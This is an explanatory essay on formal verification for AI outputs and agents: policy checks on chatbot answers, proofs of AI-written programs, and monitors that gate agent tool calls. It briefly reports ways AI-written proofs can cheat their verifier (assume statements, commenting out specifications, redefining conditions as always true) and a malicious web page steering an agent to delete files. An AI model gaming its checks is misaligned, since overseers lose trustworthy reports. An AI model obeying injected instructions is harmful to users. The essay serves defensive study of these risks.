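Chatbots mostly make claims about ordinary matters such as refunds and parental leave. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works.

The service first turns the policy into logic. A language model goes through the document piece by piece and writes each rule it finds as a formula with named variables. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and warns about rules that contradict each other. Experts can read the rules, either in formal notation or in English built from templates, and correct them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule as an example:

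isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose an employee writes that she works full-time, has been with the company for 18 months and would like to take parental leave, and the chatbot tells her that she is eligible. Three language models separately translate this exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, compares the translations. If they agree, it looks for a case in which the policy and the premises hold but the claim does not. There is no such case here, so the claim is valid. The main verdicts are:

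| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The policy and the premises imply the claim |
| Invalid | They imply that the claim is false |
| Satisfiable | They allow the claim to be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagreed about the translation |

The solver tests for "impossible" before "valid", because anything follows from contradictory premises. In one test with an airline's policy, a passenger had been refused boarding. One rule denied a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another gave a refund to anyone refused boarding. The translation had missed that the second rule was an exception to the first. The solver returned "impossible" and listed both rules, so the experts knew which rules to check.

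The parental leave rule works in only one direction. If someone with eight months' service asks for leave and the chatbot refuses, the verdict is "satisfiable", because nothing in the rule excludes people with shorter service. If the handbook meant to exclude them, the formal rule is too weak.

A solver can work through combinations of rules better than a language model. An and colleagues give the example of a senior who has $35.40 and asks a chatbot whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot answers no. The ordinary price is $35.75, and two Claude models judged the answer valid. But the solver found that a visitor who buys $15 of park credit for $9 pays about $35.34 in total, even though the senior discount is then smaller.

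Even this result depends on how one phrase was translated. The policy puts a 10 per cent tax on "the final expense", which was translated as the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full admission fee of $38.125, the total would be about $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right.

### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The paper by An and colleagues reports 99.4 per cent, but for something different.

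They started from an existing set of questions and answers about policy documents. They kept 377 correct answers and assembled 186 others that the service should not approve, mostly by removing or changing the conditions in correct answers. The service judged each of the 563 examples three times, using policy rules that no person had reviewed:

| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
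| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, and the 99.4 per cent is the share that were not. An and colleagues call this "soundness", although a strictly sound checker would make no wrong approvals. The service approved only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent. Of the 179 answers it approved, 94.4 per cent were correct.

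A service that never approved anything would score 100 per cent on their measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and report the other figures alongside it. They defend it by arguing that a company handling thousands of exchanges a day wants to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval, and can revise unapproved answers or pass them to a person. That is reasonable for the company, but a customer who has just received an approved answer should care more about the 94.4 per cent.

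The wrong approvals probably came from the translations, since the solver's reasoning is sound. With one translation of each answer instead of three, the service made 27 wrong approvals and approved 28 per cent of the correct answers. A panel of three language models that judged each answer directly, and approved it only if unanimous, made 30 wrong approvals and approved 32.4 per cent of the correct answers. So adding a solver made little difference by itself. Most of the improvement came from requiring three translations to agree, which also reduced the service's correct approvals by about half.

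Expert review also helped in a small study of Ryanair's refund policy. After experts spent several hours revising the rules, wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 tests, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. The experts had used some of those tests while revising the rules, though about a third were new.

A "valid" verdict covers only what the variables can express. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the solver may find the claim valid. The service would probably list the fake note as untranslated, but someone would have to check that list to notice the problem.

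### Exact proofs from uncertain inputs

A valid verdict means that the claim follows if the rules and premises are right. One can call this a *conditional certificate*, because the proof is exact but relies on a fact or score that a model supplied and nobody proved.

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) builds certificates of this kind for patents. A language-processing system divides a patent claim into its elements and scores each from 0 to 1 for how well it matches a product. Lean code then accounts for dependencies between elements, combines the scores into a weighted percentage called coverage, and produces a proof for the kernel to check. Koomullil compares this to a verified calculator, which gets the arithmetic right whatever figures the user enters.

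In a simplified example, three independent elements of equal weight have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A kernel can certify that the coverage, which is their average, is 70 per cent. If the product doesn't contain the third element, that element's score should have been 0 and the coverage about 57 per cent. The certificate for 70 per cent remains correct, because it concerns only the scores as given. The error could matter in court, since literal infringement requires the product to contain every element of the claim.

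Lean has also verified less of this pipeline than the title might suggest. It has checked the coverage calculation, including that the result lies between 0 and 100, but most of the theorems about the other legal analyses have only informal proof sketches. Koomullil labels which results Lean has checked. The case study uses an invented claim about a memory module and no real product, so it provides no evidence about how good the scores are.

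Conditional certificates are still useful because they remove one source of error and show what remains to be checked. But calling a patent opinion formally verified would be misleading if a model guessed the numbers its conclusion depends on.

### Testing a translation

Comparing several translations, as AWS does, catches mistakes that only some of the models make. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a tool that also treats persistent disagreement between translations as a sign that the requirement itself has more than one plausible reading. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can share a misreading.

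Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, measured how reliable agreement between translations is on 20 security requirements for AWS systems, with experts judging the results. Choosing the formula that most translations agreed on gave an unsafe result in five cases.

Their alternative starts from how people will use the formula, which doesn't have to match the sentence exactly. A formula that a system enforces can safely be too strict, since it then blocks some acceptable cases but lets no violation through, while one that someone relies on as an assumption can safely be too loose.

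Take the requirement that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A language model might propose three formulas, from strict to loose:

- both computers prove their identity cryptographically, and the request carries a signed token authorising payments;
- both computers prove their identity cryptographically;
- the request carries some valid credential.

A solver can establish that each formula implies the next. To choose one to enforce, the method starts with a strict formula that a language model has judged sufficient. It then asks the model about only the cases that the next formula allows and the current one forbids. In the first step, such a case is a service where both computers always prove their identity but some requests carry no token. If the model judges that such a service still meets the requirement, the method moves to the looser formula. Otherwise it stops.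 A mistaken refusal leaves the formula stricter than necessary, so only a mistaken acceptance can let a violation through.

Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the method is safe if the model never wrongly accepts, which is another conditional guarantee. The method was safe in all 20 cases. When they asked the same model about each formula as a whole, the result was unsafe in five cases, and in six more the model rejected every formula. But 20 cases are few. Among a further 152 requirements, they confirmed three unsafe choices by hand, and there may be others, because they inspected only the results that another language model had flagged.

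Back-translation is another test. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model turn a sentence into a formula, the formula back into a sentence, and the new sentence into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on parts of Texas law. The method can miss anything lost in the first step. For example, if "the program sorts the list" becomes a formula that requires only that the output be in order, translating it into English and back can produce the same formula. The check then passes, although both formulas allow a program that always returns an empty list. A person who compared the two English sentences would have a better chance of noticing the error.

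Another way to check a specification is to try to prove consequences that a correct one should have. For example, a sorted list should be as long as the original, but this does not follow from "the output is in order", because the empty list is always in order. A stronger test is to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. A specification that also requires each number to occur as often in the output as in the input passes this test. If a theorem has hypotheses, finding one example that satisfies all of them shows that the theorem is not vacuously true.

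Concrete cases can provide a similar check. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a language model generate specific instances of a problem and use a solver to test the general formula against them. They report near-perfect precision for the answers that pass. But if the same model misreads the problem when writing both the formula and the instances, the two may agree even though the formula is wrong.

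Someone also has to read the formal version, and its form makes a large difference to how accurately they read it. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to rules about who may access a system. With readable summaries of what the rules allowed, accuracy on the hardest part of the task rose from 39 to 93 per cent.

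### Why the intention stays outside the proof

None of these tests can become a proof that a formula captures what someone meant. A proof needs formal premises, so someone would first have to write the intention as a formula. One could then prove the two formulas equivalent, but not that the new one captures the intention, and adding a third formula would leave the same gap. According to Acar and Goldweber, any method of autoformalisation must rely on some judgment that a formula captures the original sentence.

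Proving two formulas equivalent can still help if one is easier to judge. A person can read the two conditions for sorting in a minute, while a fast sorting program may take much longer to understand. Comparator did something similar for the Riemann Hypothesis when it matched the statement in Alpöge's library to a version that experts had already vetted.

Sometimes no one has settled what a sentence is intended to mean. The Ryanair policy offers a possible refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but An and colleagues could not tell whether this includes passengers who waited and then travelled. Each reading can be written as a formula, and a solver can reason correctly from either, but someone at the airline has to decide which reading the policy intends.

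## Proving that generated programs meet their specification

Once someone has decided what the specification should require, an AI system can write a program together with a proof that the program meets it. A program's specification usually has two parts. A *precondition* is what the program may assume about its input, and a *postcondition* is what must be true when it finishes. For a program that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n, the precondition might be n ≥ 0 and the postcondition that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. If someone runs the program with n = −3, the proof does not apply.

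### Verification conditions

The directory cleaner described earlier explored folders by itself. A simpler one receives a list of paths from an AI system and tests each path before deleting it:

```
deleted := {}
i := 0
while i < length(paths)
  invariant: every path in deleted lies inside the directory
{
  if inside(paths[i]) {
    delete(paths[i])
    add paths[i] to deleted
  }
  i := i + 1
}
```

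The function `inside` follows links to find where a file is stored. The record `deleted` exists only for the proof, and the postcondition is that every path in it lies inside the directory.

The loop can run any number of times, so a verifier can't examine each pass separately. It relies on a *loop invariant*, which has to hold only when the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that every path deleted so far lies inside the directory. From the program and the invariant, the verifier generates formulas called *verification conditions*. If they are all true, the program meets its specification. There are three to check:

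1. The invariant holds at the start. `deleted` is empty, so it contains no path outside the directory.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Suppose every path in `deleted` lies inside the directory, and the next path is p. If `inside(p)` is true, the program adds p, and every path in the enlarged set still lies inside. If it is false, the set does not change.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition. In this program they are the same condition, so there is nothing more to prove.

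Writing D for the set of deleted paths, the main case of the second check is the formula

(∀q ∈ D: inside(q)) ∧ inside(p) → ∀q ∈ D ∪ {p}: inside(q).

An SMT solver can prove this. If the programmer had forgotten the test, `inside(p)` would be missing from the left side, and the solver could find a counterexample, namely any p outside the directory.

The proof assumes that `inside` and `delete` meet their own specifications, which someone has to prove separately or trust. A `delete` that follows links nested inside a folder, as in the incident with the 614 junctions, would violate this assumption. The specification would also have to require the program to delete every listed path inside the directory, because otherwise a program that does nothing would satisfy it.

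### Finding the invariant

Checking an invariant is mechanical, but finding one that is strong enough can be hard. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program adds the numbers up to n by keeping a counter i and a running total s. One invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2. When the loop ends, the loop condition i < n is false, so i ≥ n, but the postcondition requires the total for exactly n. The verifier therefore rejects this correct program unless it also has the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, which together with i ≥ n forces i to equal n.

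Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, describe a harder case, a program that reverses the digits of a number. It moves digits one at a time from `cur` to `res`. Starting from 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes through

(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321).

No simple formula links `res` to the original number partway through the reversal. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the invariant that applying the specification's reversal to the current values of `cur` and `res` gives the expected answer. This holds at the start, and moving one digit does not change the final result. When `cur` reaches 0, no digits are left to move, so `res` is the answer. The model wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in about two minutes. The benchmark's own proof, which the model did not have, uses essentially the same invariant.

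No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every correct program, but a model only has to find one for the program at hand.

Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust) send verification conditions to an SMT solver. The author supplies invariants and hints, and the solver does the rest of the proof. Lean requires a complete proof, which is usually more work, but other people can recheck it with other kernels. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that nobody can recheck a Verus result outside Verus, so the solver is part of the trusted base.

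### Code that carries its proof

In 1997 George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code* for people who want to run a program from someone they don't trust. The consumer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only a certain region of memory. The producer sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer's computer generates the verification conditions from the program and checks whether the proof establishes them. If it does, the program can run at full speed without being monitored for violations of that policy.

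The consumer must generate the conditions, because a dishonest producer could otherwise attach a valid proof about a different program. This also protects against tampering in transit. If someone alters the program, the consumer rejects it unless the proof is valid for the altered version, in which case that version also obeys the policy.

The scheme suits code written by AI because the consumer doesn't have to trust the AI, and AI can increasingly do the producer's difficult job of finding the proof.

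Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company sells verification for Rust, use a similar arrangement. Their agents may fill in only the proof, and the theorem and the Lean code around it must match the original byte for byte. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean checks it again in a clean copy of the project. However, the theorem is about a Lean translation of the Rust program, so applying it to the Rust program requires trusting the translator. They ran 105 translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement with the Rust originals, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the translator is correct.

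A Dafny author writes the program and the hints in the same file, which allows more ways to cheat. The keyword `assume` makes Dafny accept a fact without proof, and other markers switch off verification. Breen and colleagues search for these constructs and check that the original preconditions and postconditions are still there. They also ask a language model to look for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition to be always true. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, worried that a model might open a comment in one block of code and close it in a later one, commenting out the specification between them, but no model tried this.

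### Programs for a given specification

Bursuc and colleagues use the word *vericoding* for writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, software documentation and earlier benchmarks, and had language models translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They tested nine models on most of the specifications that passed their quality checks. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the error messages after each failure.

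| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

People usually quote the last column, but the column before it is more relevant to someone who relies on a single model. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. So roughly a quarter of the sampled successes were proofs of something other than what the original task intended.

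Lean proof scores were also low in *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on code, specifications and proofs separately across 189 Lean tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks but proved only 4.9 per cent of the theorems in one attempt. The best result with repeated feedback from Lean was 20.1 per cent.

About seven months later, Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, announced that the system from his company, Harmonic, had settled 183 of the 189 theorems. Each theorem claims that a reference program meets its reference specification. The system proved 160 and found counterexamples to the other 23, even though at least two people had reviewed every task and tests had exercised every line of every program. These are the company's own figures, but a counterexample is easy to check.

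The best results of 2026 come from systems that can try again after each failure. Breen and colleagues tested theirs on DafnyBench, where the program is given, and on 250 competition problems for which it had to write the program as well. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, assembled 1,006 competition problems in Rust and gave each model one attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues worked on a slightly different version of that collection, with 1,007 problems. In all these tests the specification was given:

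| Test | Language | Written by the model | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breen and colleagues, DafnyBench | Dafny | Proof hints | Repeated | 92.7% |
| Breen and colleagues, competition problems | Dafny | Program and proof hints | Repeated | 56.4% |
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Verus | Proof | One | 13.8% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Lean | Proof | Up to 40 | 100% |

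Most of the jump from 13.8 to 100 per cent probably has causes other than Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, and it solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. A newer model with repeated feedback therefore does nearly as well in Verus, though the reference proofs had been public for months and Opus 5.5 may have seen them in training.

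The Lean run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Before it began, software and agents had to restate every specification in a form that could be translated into Lean. Tests confirmed 658 of the restatements. For another 178, the only check was a review of a sample of 40. The reviews found no mistakes, but the claim that no specification was wrong or weakened is less certain than the proofs.

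Proving that a short program meets a given specification now takes few resources and is close to routine. Writing both the program and its proof is harder, and Breen and colleagues' system did so for only 28 per cent of the hardest competition problems.

### When the model also writes the specification

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives a model an English description of each problem. The model writes a formal specification and has to prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. It then writes a program and has to prove that the program satisfies the reference specification. The best systems originally completed only one of the 161 problems.

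In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the CLEVER benchmark with newer agents, and the best completed 59 problems. The hidden specifications were the main obstacle. The agents flagged 80 of the 161 as arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted them all. A model that writes a correct specification cannot prove it equivalent to a wrong one, so the benchmark penalised correct answers. On problems with sound premises, the agents succeeded up to 96.2 per cent of the time, but that figure relies partly on the agents' own judgment of whether a specification was valid.

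Most users have no hidden specification to compare with. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines what "verified" means in that situation by reproducing an earlier method in which a model translates a programming task into Dafny, verifies it, and converts the result to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs would terminate and would not, for example, read past the end of an array, but it had proved nothing general about whether their answers were right.

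Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, though Vempaty and colleagues note that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference. They object to reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness, but they don't blame the earlier method, whose example prompts contain no postconditions.

The paper's own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, which another agent writes. Even so, 11.5 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.8 per cent on another. If the tools and the tests are right, the specifications for those programs must have been wrong.

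### A verified program with two faults

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. According to Lean, a general-purpose AI converted the library, passed its test suite and proved the code correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original:

decompress(compress(data)) = data, for any data smaller than one gigabyte.

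kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break it. The blogger gave a Claude agent a copy of the code without its theorems or documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent mainly used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. After about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. It had found two faults elsewhere.

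The first bug was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no specification or proofs. A ZIP file's header lists the size of the compressed data. lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the size of the file, so it crashed on a 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes. The standard `unzip` program handles such files without trouble.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into that space, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Attackers can use such errors to take over a program. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

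The blog post's title is a little unfair to Lean, since none of the theorems was false. But the compression theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, and an attacker can send any file. Ruling out the first fault would require a different theorem, for example that given any sequence of bytes, the program either extracts the files or reports an error, and never reserves more than a stated amount of memory.

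Proving more theorems about lean-zip's own code would not have revealed the second fault, because the proofs are about Lean definitions and assume that the runtime executes them correctly.

kirancodes compares the result with a study from 2011 that tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. In CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, the study found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes but did find some in the unverified front end.

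### From seL4 to AI-written proofs

The C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4 are the best-known examples of software that people verified by hand. CompCert's main theorem is that the compiled program behaves only as the source program allows. The main theorem for seL4 is that its C code does only what its specification allows. The first seL4 proof, from 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. CompCert took several person-years.

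*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the verification of another kernel, xv6, on RISC-V processors. Many Claude Code agents working in parallel wrote 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). That is about eight times the length of the original seL4 proof, but length is a poor basis for comparing the two achievements because xv6 is a small teaching kernel and agents may write longer proofs than necessary.

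Nobody has to read most of those lines. The agents also wrote specifications for the individual functions, but Rocq rejects the proof of the top-level theorem if these conflict, so people can concentrate on that theorem. The proof's length does slow the work down, because the agents have to wait for Rocq to recheck it after each change.

Agents have more difficulty with large projects than with short programs. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 multi-module Lean projects, attributes the remaining gap to trouble organising a whole project, because the agents were skilled enough at individual proofs.

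Companies mostly verify small, critical components. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists Microsoft's work on production code in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, and a library of verified privacy tools that Amazon uses in a data-sharing service. Metz, who covers the subject for the New York Times, reports that several start-ups hope to do in hours or days what takes experts years by hand, but that someone must first specify how an application should behave. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well their benchmark results will carry over to customers' code, which has no written specification.

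### What the proofs usually cover

Programmers routinely prove *memory safety*, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Languages such as Lean and the safe part of Rust largely enforce it through their type systems, so programmers using them seldom need a separate proof. Most of the benchmarks test *functional correctness*, meaning that every output is the right one for its input.

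Researchers also prove that programs don't leak certain information. Suppose a program holds a secret key and prints a report that should not depend on it. Two runs with different keys, and otherwise the same input, must print the same report. No single run can violate this requirement, so it isn't a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A verifier can still handle it by treating two copies of the program as one larger program and finding an invariant that links them. The seL4 kernel has a proof of this general kind, about information passing between programs that should be isolated.

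These proofs usually don't cover how long a program takes to run. A login program, for example, might compare a guess with the stored password letter by letter and stop at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, but a guess with the correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who measures the delay can work out the password one letter at a time. Such a leak is called a *side channel*. Power consumption and the processor's cache can provide others. Cryptographers sometimes prove that the steps a program takes don't depend on its secrets, but they have to assume that each step takes the same time whatever data it handles.

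Specifications also usually omit speed requirements. Breen and colleagues converted their verified solutions to 127 easy and medium competition problems into Python and ran the original tests. Only 38 passed. Another 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowdown came from the conversion to Python and the rest from slow algorithms, which are often easier to verify than fast ones and satisfy the specification equally well.

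Proofs also commonly leave out the hardware. A verified compiler can extend a proof from source code to machine instructions, and the xv6 proof includes a model of the processor. But a chip can still run a correct program incorrectly if it has a design fault or a stray particle flips a bit.

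## Checking an agent's actions before they run

The proofs in the previous section are about program text. When a language model chooses an agent's actions, there is usually no program text from which to prove what it will choose. But people can put a *gate* between the agent and its tools, which is a small program that checks each action the agent proposes and permits or blocks it. The gate doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, because it checks each action after the agent proposes it. If the gate blocks every deletion outside the directory, the cleaning assistant cannot delete an outside file, whether it tries to by mistake or on purpose.

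### Security automata

Fred Schneider, who had helped to define safety and liveness in 1985, later worked out which policies such a mechanism can enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes a policy by a *security automaton*, which has four parts:

- a set of states, which record whatever the policy needs to remember about the run so far;
- one or more starting states;
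- a set of input symbols, which are the steps the monitored program may attempt;
- transitions, which give the next state for a current state and an attempted step.

Before each step, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state. If it does, the program takes the step and the automaton moves to the new state; otherwise, the monitor stops the program. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every step. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which has no transition for sending.

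For the cleaning assistant, the rule against deleting outside files needs only one state, because nothing earlier in the run matters. Suppose the user also wants a backup before any deletion. Two states are then enough:

| Current state | Attempted step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | Complete a backup | Backed up |
| No backup | Any other step except a deletion | No backup |
| Backed up | Delete a file inside the directory | Backed up |
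| Backed up | Any step except a deletion | Backed up |

The table has no row for deleting a file before the backup, or for deleting an outside file at any time. The gate therefore blocks the assistant from deleting an old cache file until it has made a backup, and always blocks it from deleting the user's thesis, which is in another folder. Gates for AI agents usually return a refusal and let the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitor stops the program. He showed that letting a monitor choose between the two responses doesn't change which policies it can enforce.

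We can prove that this gate works by showing that an invariant always holds: the assistant has deleted no outside file, and has deleted nothing unless the state is "backed up". The invariant holds at the start, every row of the table preserves it, and a blocked step changes nothing. The proof doesn't depend on how the assistant chooses its actions, so it covers every run of the assistant and gate together, even if nobody can prove anything about the assistant alone. It assumes that the gate correctly identifies outside files and completed backups, and that every deletion goes through the gate.

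### Which policies a gate can enforce

A monitor that blocks every action is safe but useless, so *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) sets two requirements. A monitor must be *sound*, meaning that every run it lets through obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves runs that already obey the policy.

A gate that can only permit or block actions can enforce a policy soundly and transparently only if every violating run has a definite point after which no continuation is acceptable. This is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property. Without such a point, every finite beginning of a violating run could still continue acceptably, so a transparent gate would have to permit each action and would end up permitting the whole run. The gate must also be able to detect when a run reaches such a point, using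 only the run so far and a computation that always finishes.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that these conditions are also sufficient for gates on the tool calls of AI agents. Such a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy allows at least one run, the policy is a safety property, and an algorithm can decide whether a finite run has already violated it. Ray's main theorem is a version of this result for gates whose memory consists of a fixed number of registers, plus counters that the gate can add as new recipients or other keys appear.

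One of his examples is an assistant that must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in one day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. If the limit is $500 and the assistant has already sent a landlord $450 that day, the gate allows a transfer of $40 but then blocks another of $20. Another rule forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, and the gate needs one extra state to enforce it.

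His third example forbids emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. This is also a safety property, but no exact test exists for whether a message contains personal information. In practice, a fallible classifier has to decide, and Ray's theorem takes the answers to such tests as given. "Never do harm" has the same problem to a worse degree, because someone would first have to write a test that recognises a harmful action.

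If the assistant asks to run a script, a check made beforehand has to cover everything the script could do, and no algorithm can do that for every script. It is easier to let the script start and have a monitor check each deletion it attempts. Pérez-Acle notes that such a monitor changes what happens during the run and doesn't have to classify the program.

Some safety properties can't be enforced even though their violations are easy to recognise. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can measure the wait but can't stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of program steps, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, though that doesn't give the person waiting the resource. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

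### Why liveness and confidentiality escape

"Eventually finish cleaning" is a liveness property, so a gate never has grounds to block an action for violating it. An assistant that has read the same folder a thousand times may still finish later, and blocking it wouldn't get the directory cleaned. Schneider makes the same point about a shop. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver them.

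A gate cannot enforce confidentiality either, for a different reason. As with the program that holds a secret key, recognising a leak requires comparing runs, and a gate monitors only one. If the assistant publishes the number 0, it may be publishing a secret bit, or it may publish 0 whatever the bit is. The gate receives the same steps in both cases, so it must make the same decision.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of such requirements. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all of its runs are in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its possible runs is one of those sets. Confidentiality requirements are typically hyperproperties. So is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

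Blocking can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing every run in which the output differs from the secret adds no new runs, but the output then always reveals the bit. Removing runs cannot make a system violate a safety property, because a violation requires a bad run and removal adds none.

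A gate can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property. For example, the rule against sending messages after reading a file keeps the file's contents from leaving in a message, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

### Delaying and inserting actions

Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert its own. They call their model of such a monitor an *edit automaton*.

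Ray illustrates the difference with the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. This is not a safety property, because after any payment the confirmation may still come. An edit automaton enforces it by holding back each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releasing the payment followed by the confirmation. If no confirmation ever comes, no payment goes out and the rule still holds. A run that already obeyed the rule produces the same actions in the same order, only later. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a large class of policies in this way, including every safety property except the one that forbids all runs, some liveness properties, and some policies that are neither.

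The method works only if the program can carry on while its payment is on hold. An AI agent normally waits for the result of one tool call before it chooses the next. If it needs the bank's receipt to write the confirmation, the agent and the monitor will wait for each other forever.

Ray's gates must decide on each action immediately and can't undo an action once it has run, so they can't enforce the payment rule. He also considers gates that can replace a proposed action with another, such as by moving a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it. Replacing actions doesn't let a gate enforce any more policies, but it may let the agent finish more of its work.

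### Policies for tool calls

An agent calls a tool by giving its name and some arguments, for example `delete_file` and a path. These calls are a convenient place for a gate, and several recent systems write its rules in Cedar, an authorisation language that AWS released as open source. A policy for the cleaning assistant might be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"cleaner",
  action == Action::"delete_file",
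  resource in Folder::"cache"
);
```

Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, so with this policy alone the agent may delete files in the cache and do nothing else. The language model plays no part in the decision, so Cedar still refuses if a malicious web page causes the model to request the deletion of other files. However, the program that calls Cedar has to report which folder a file really belongs to, and it can resolve links incorrectly, just as the cleanup scripts did.

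Cedar also decides each request separately, so enforcing the backup rule would require that program to track the state. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the Dogwood language extends Cedar-style policies with conditions on earlier events, but its interpreter is not meant for production use.

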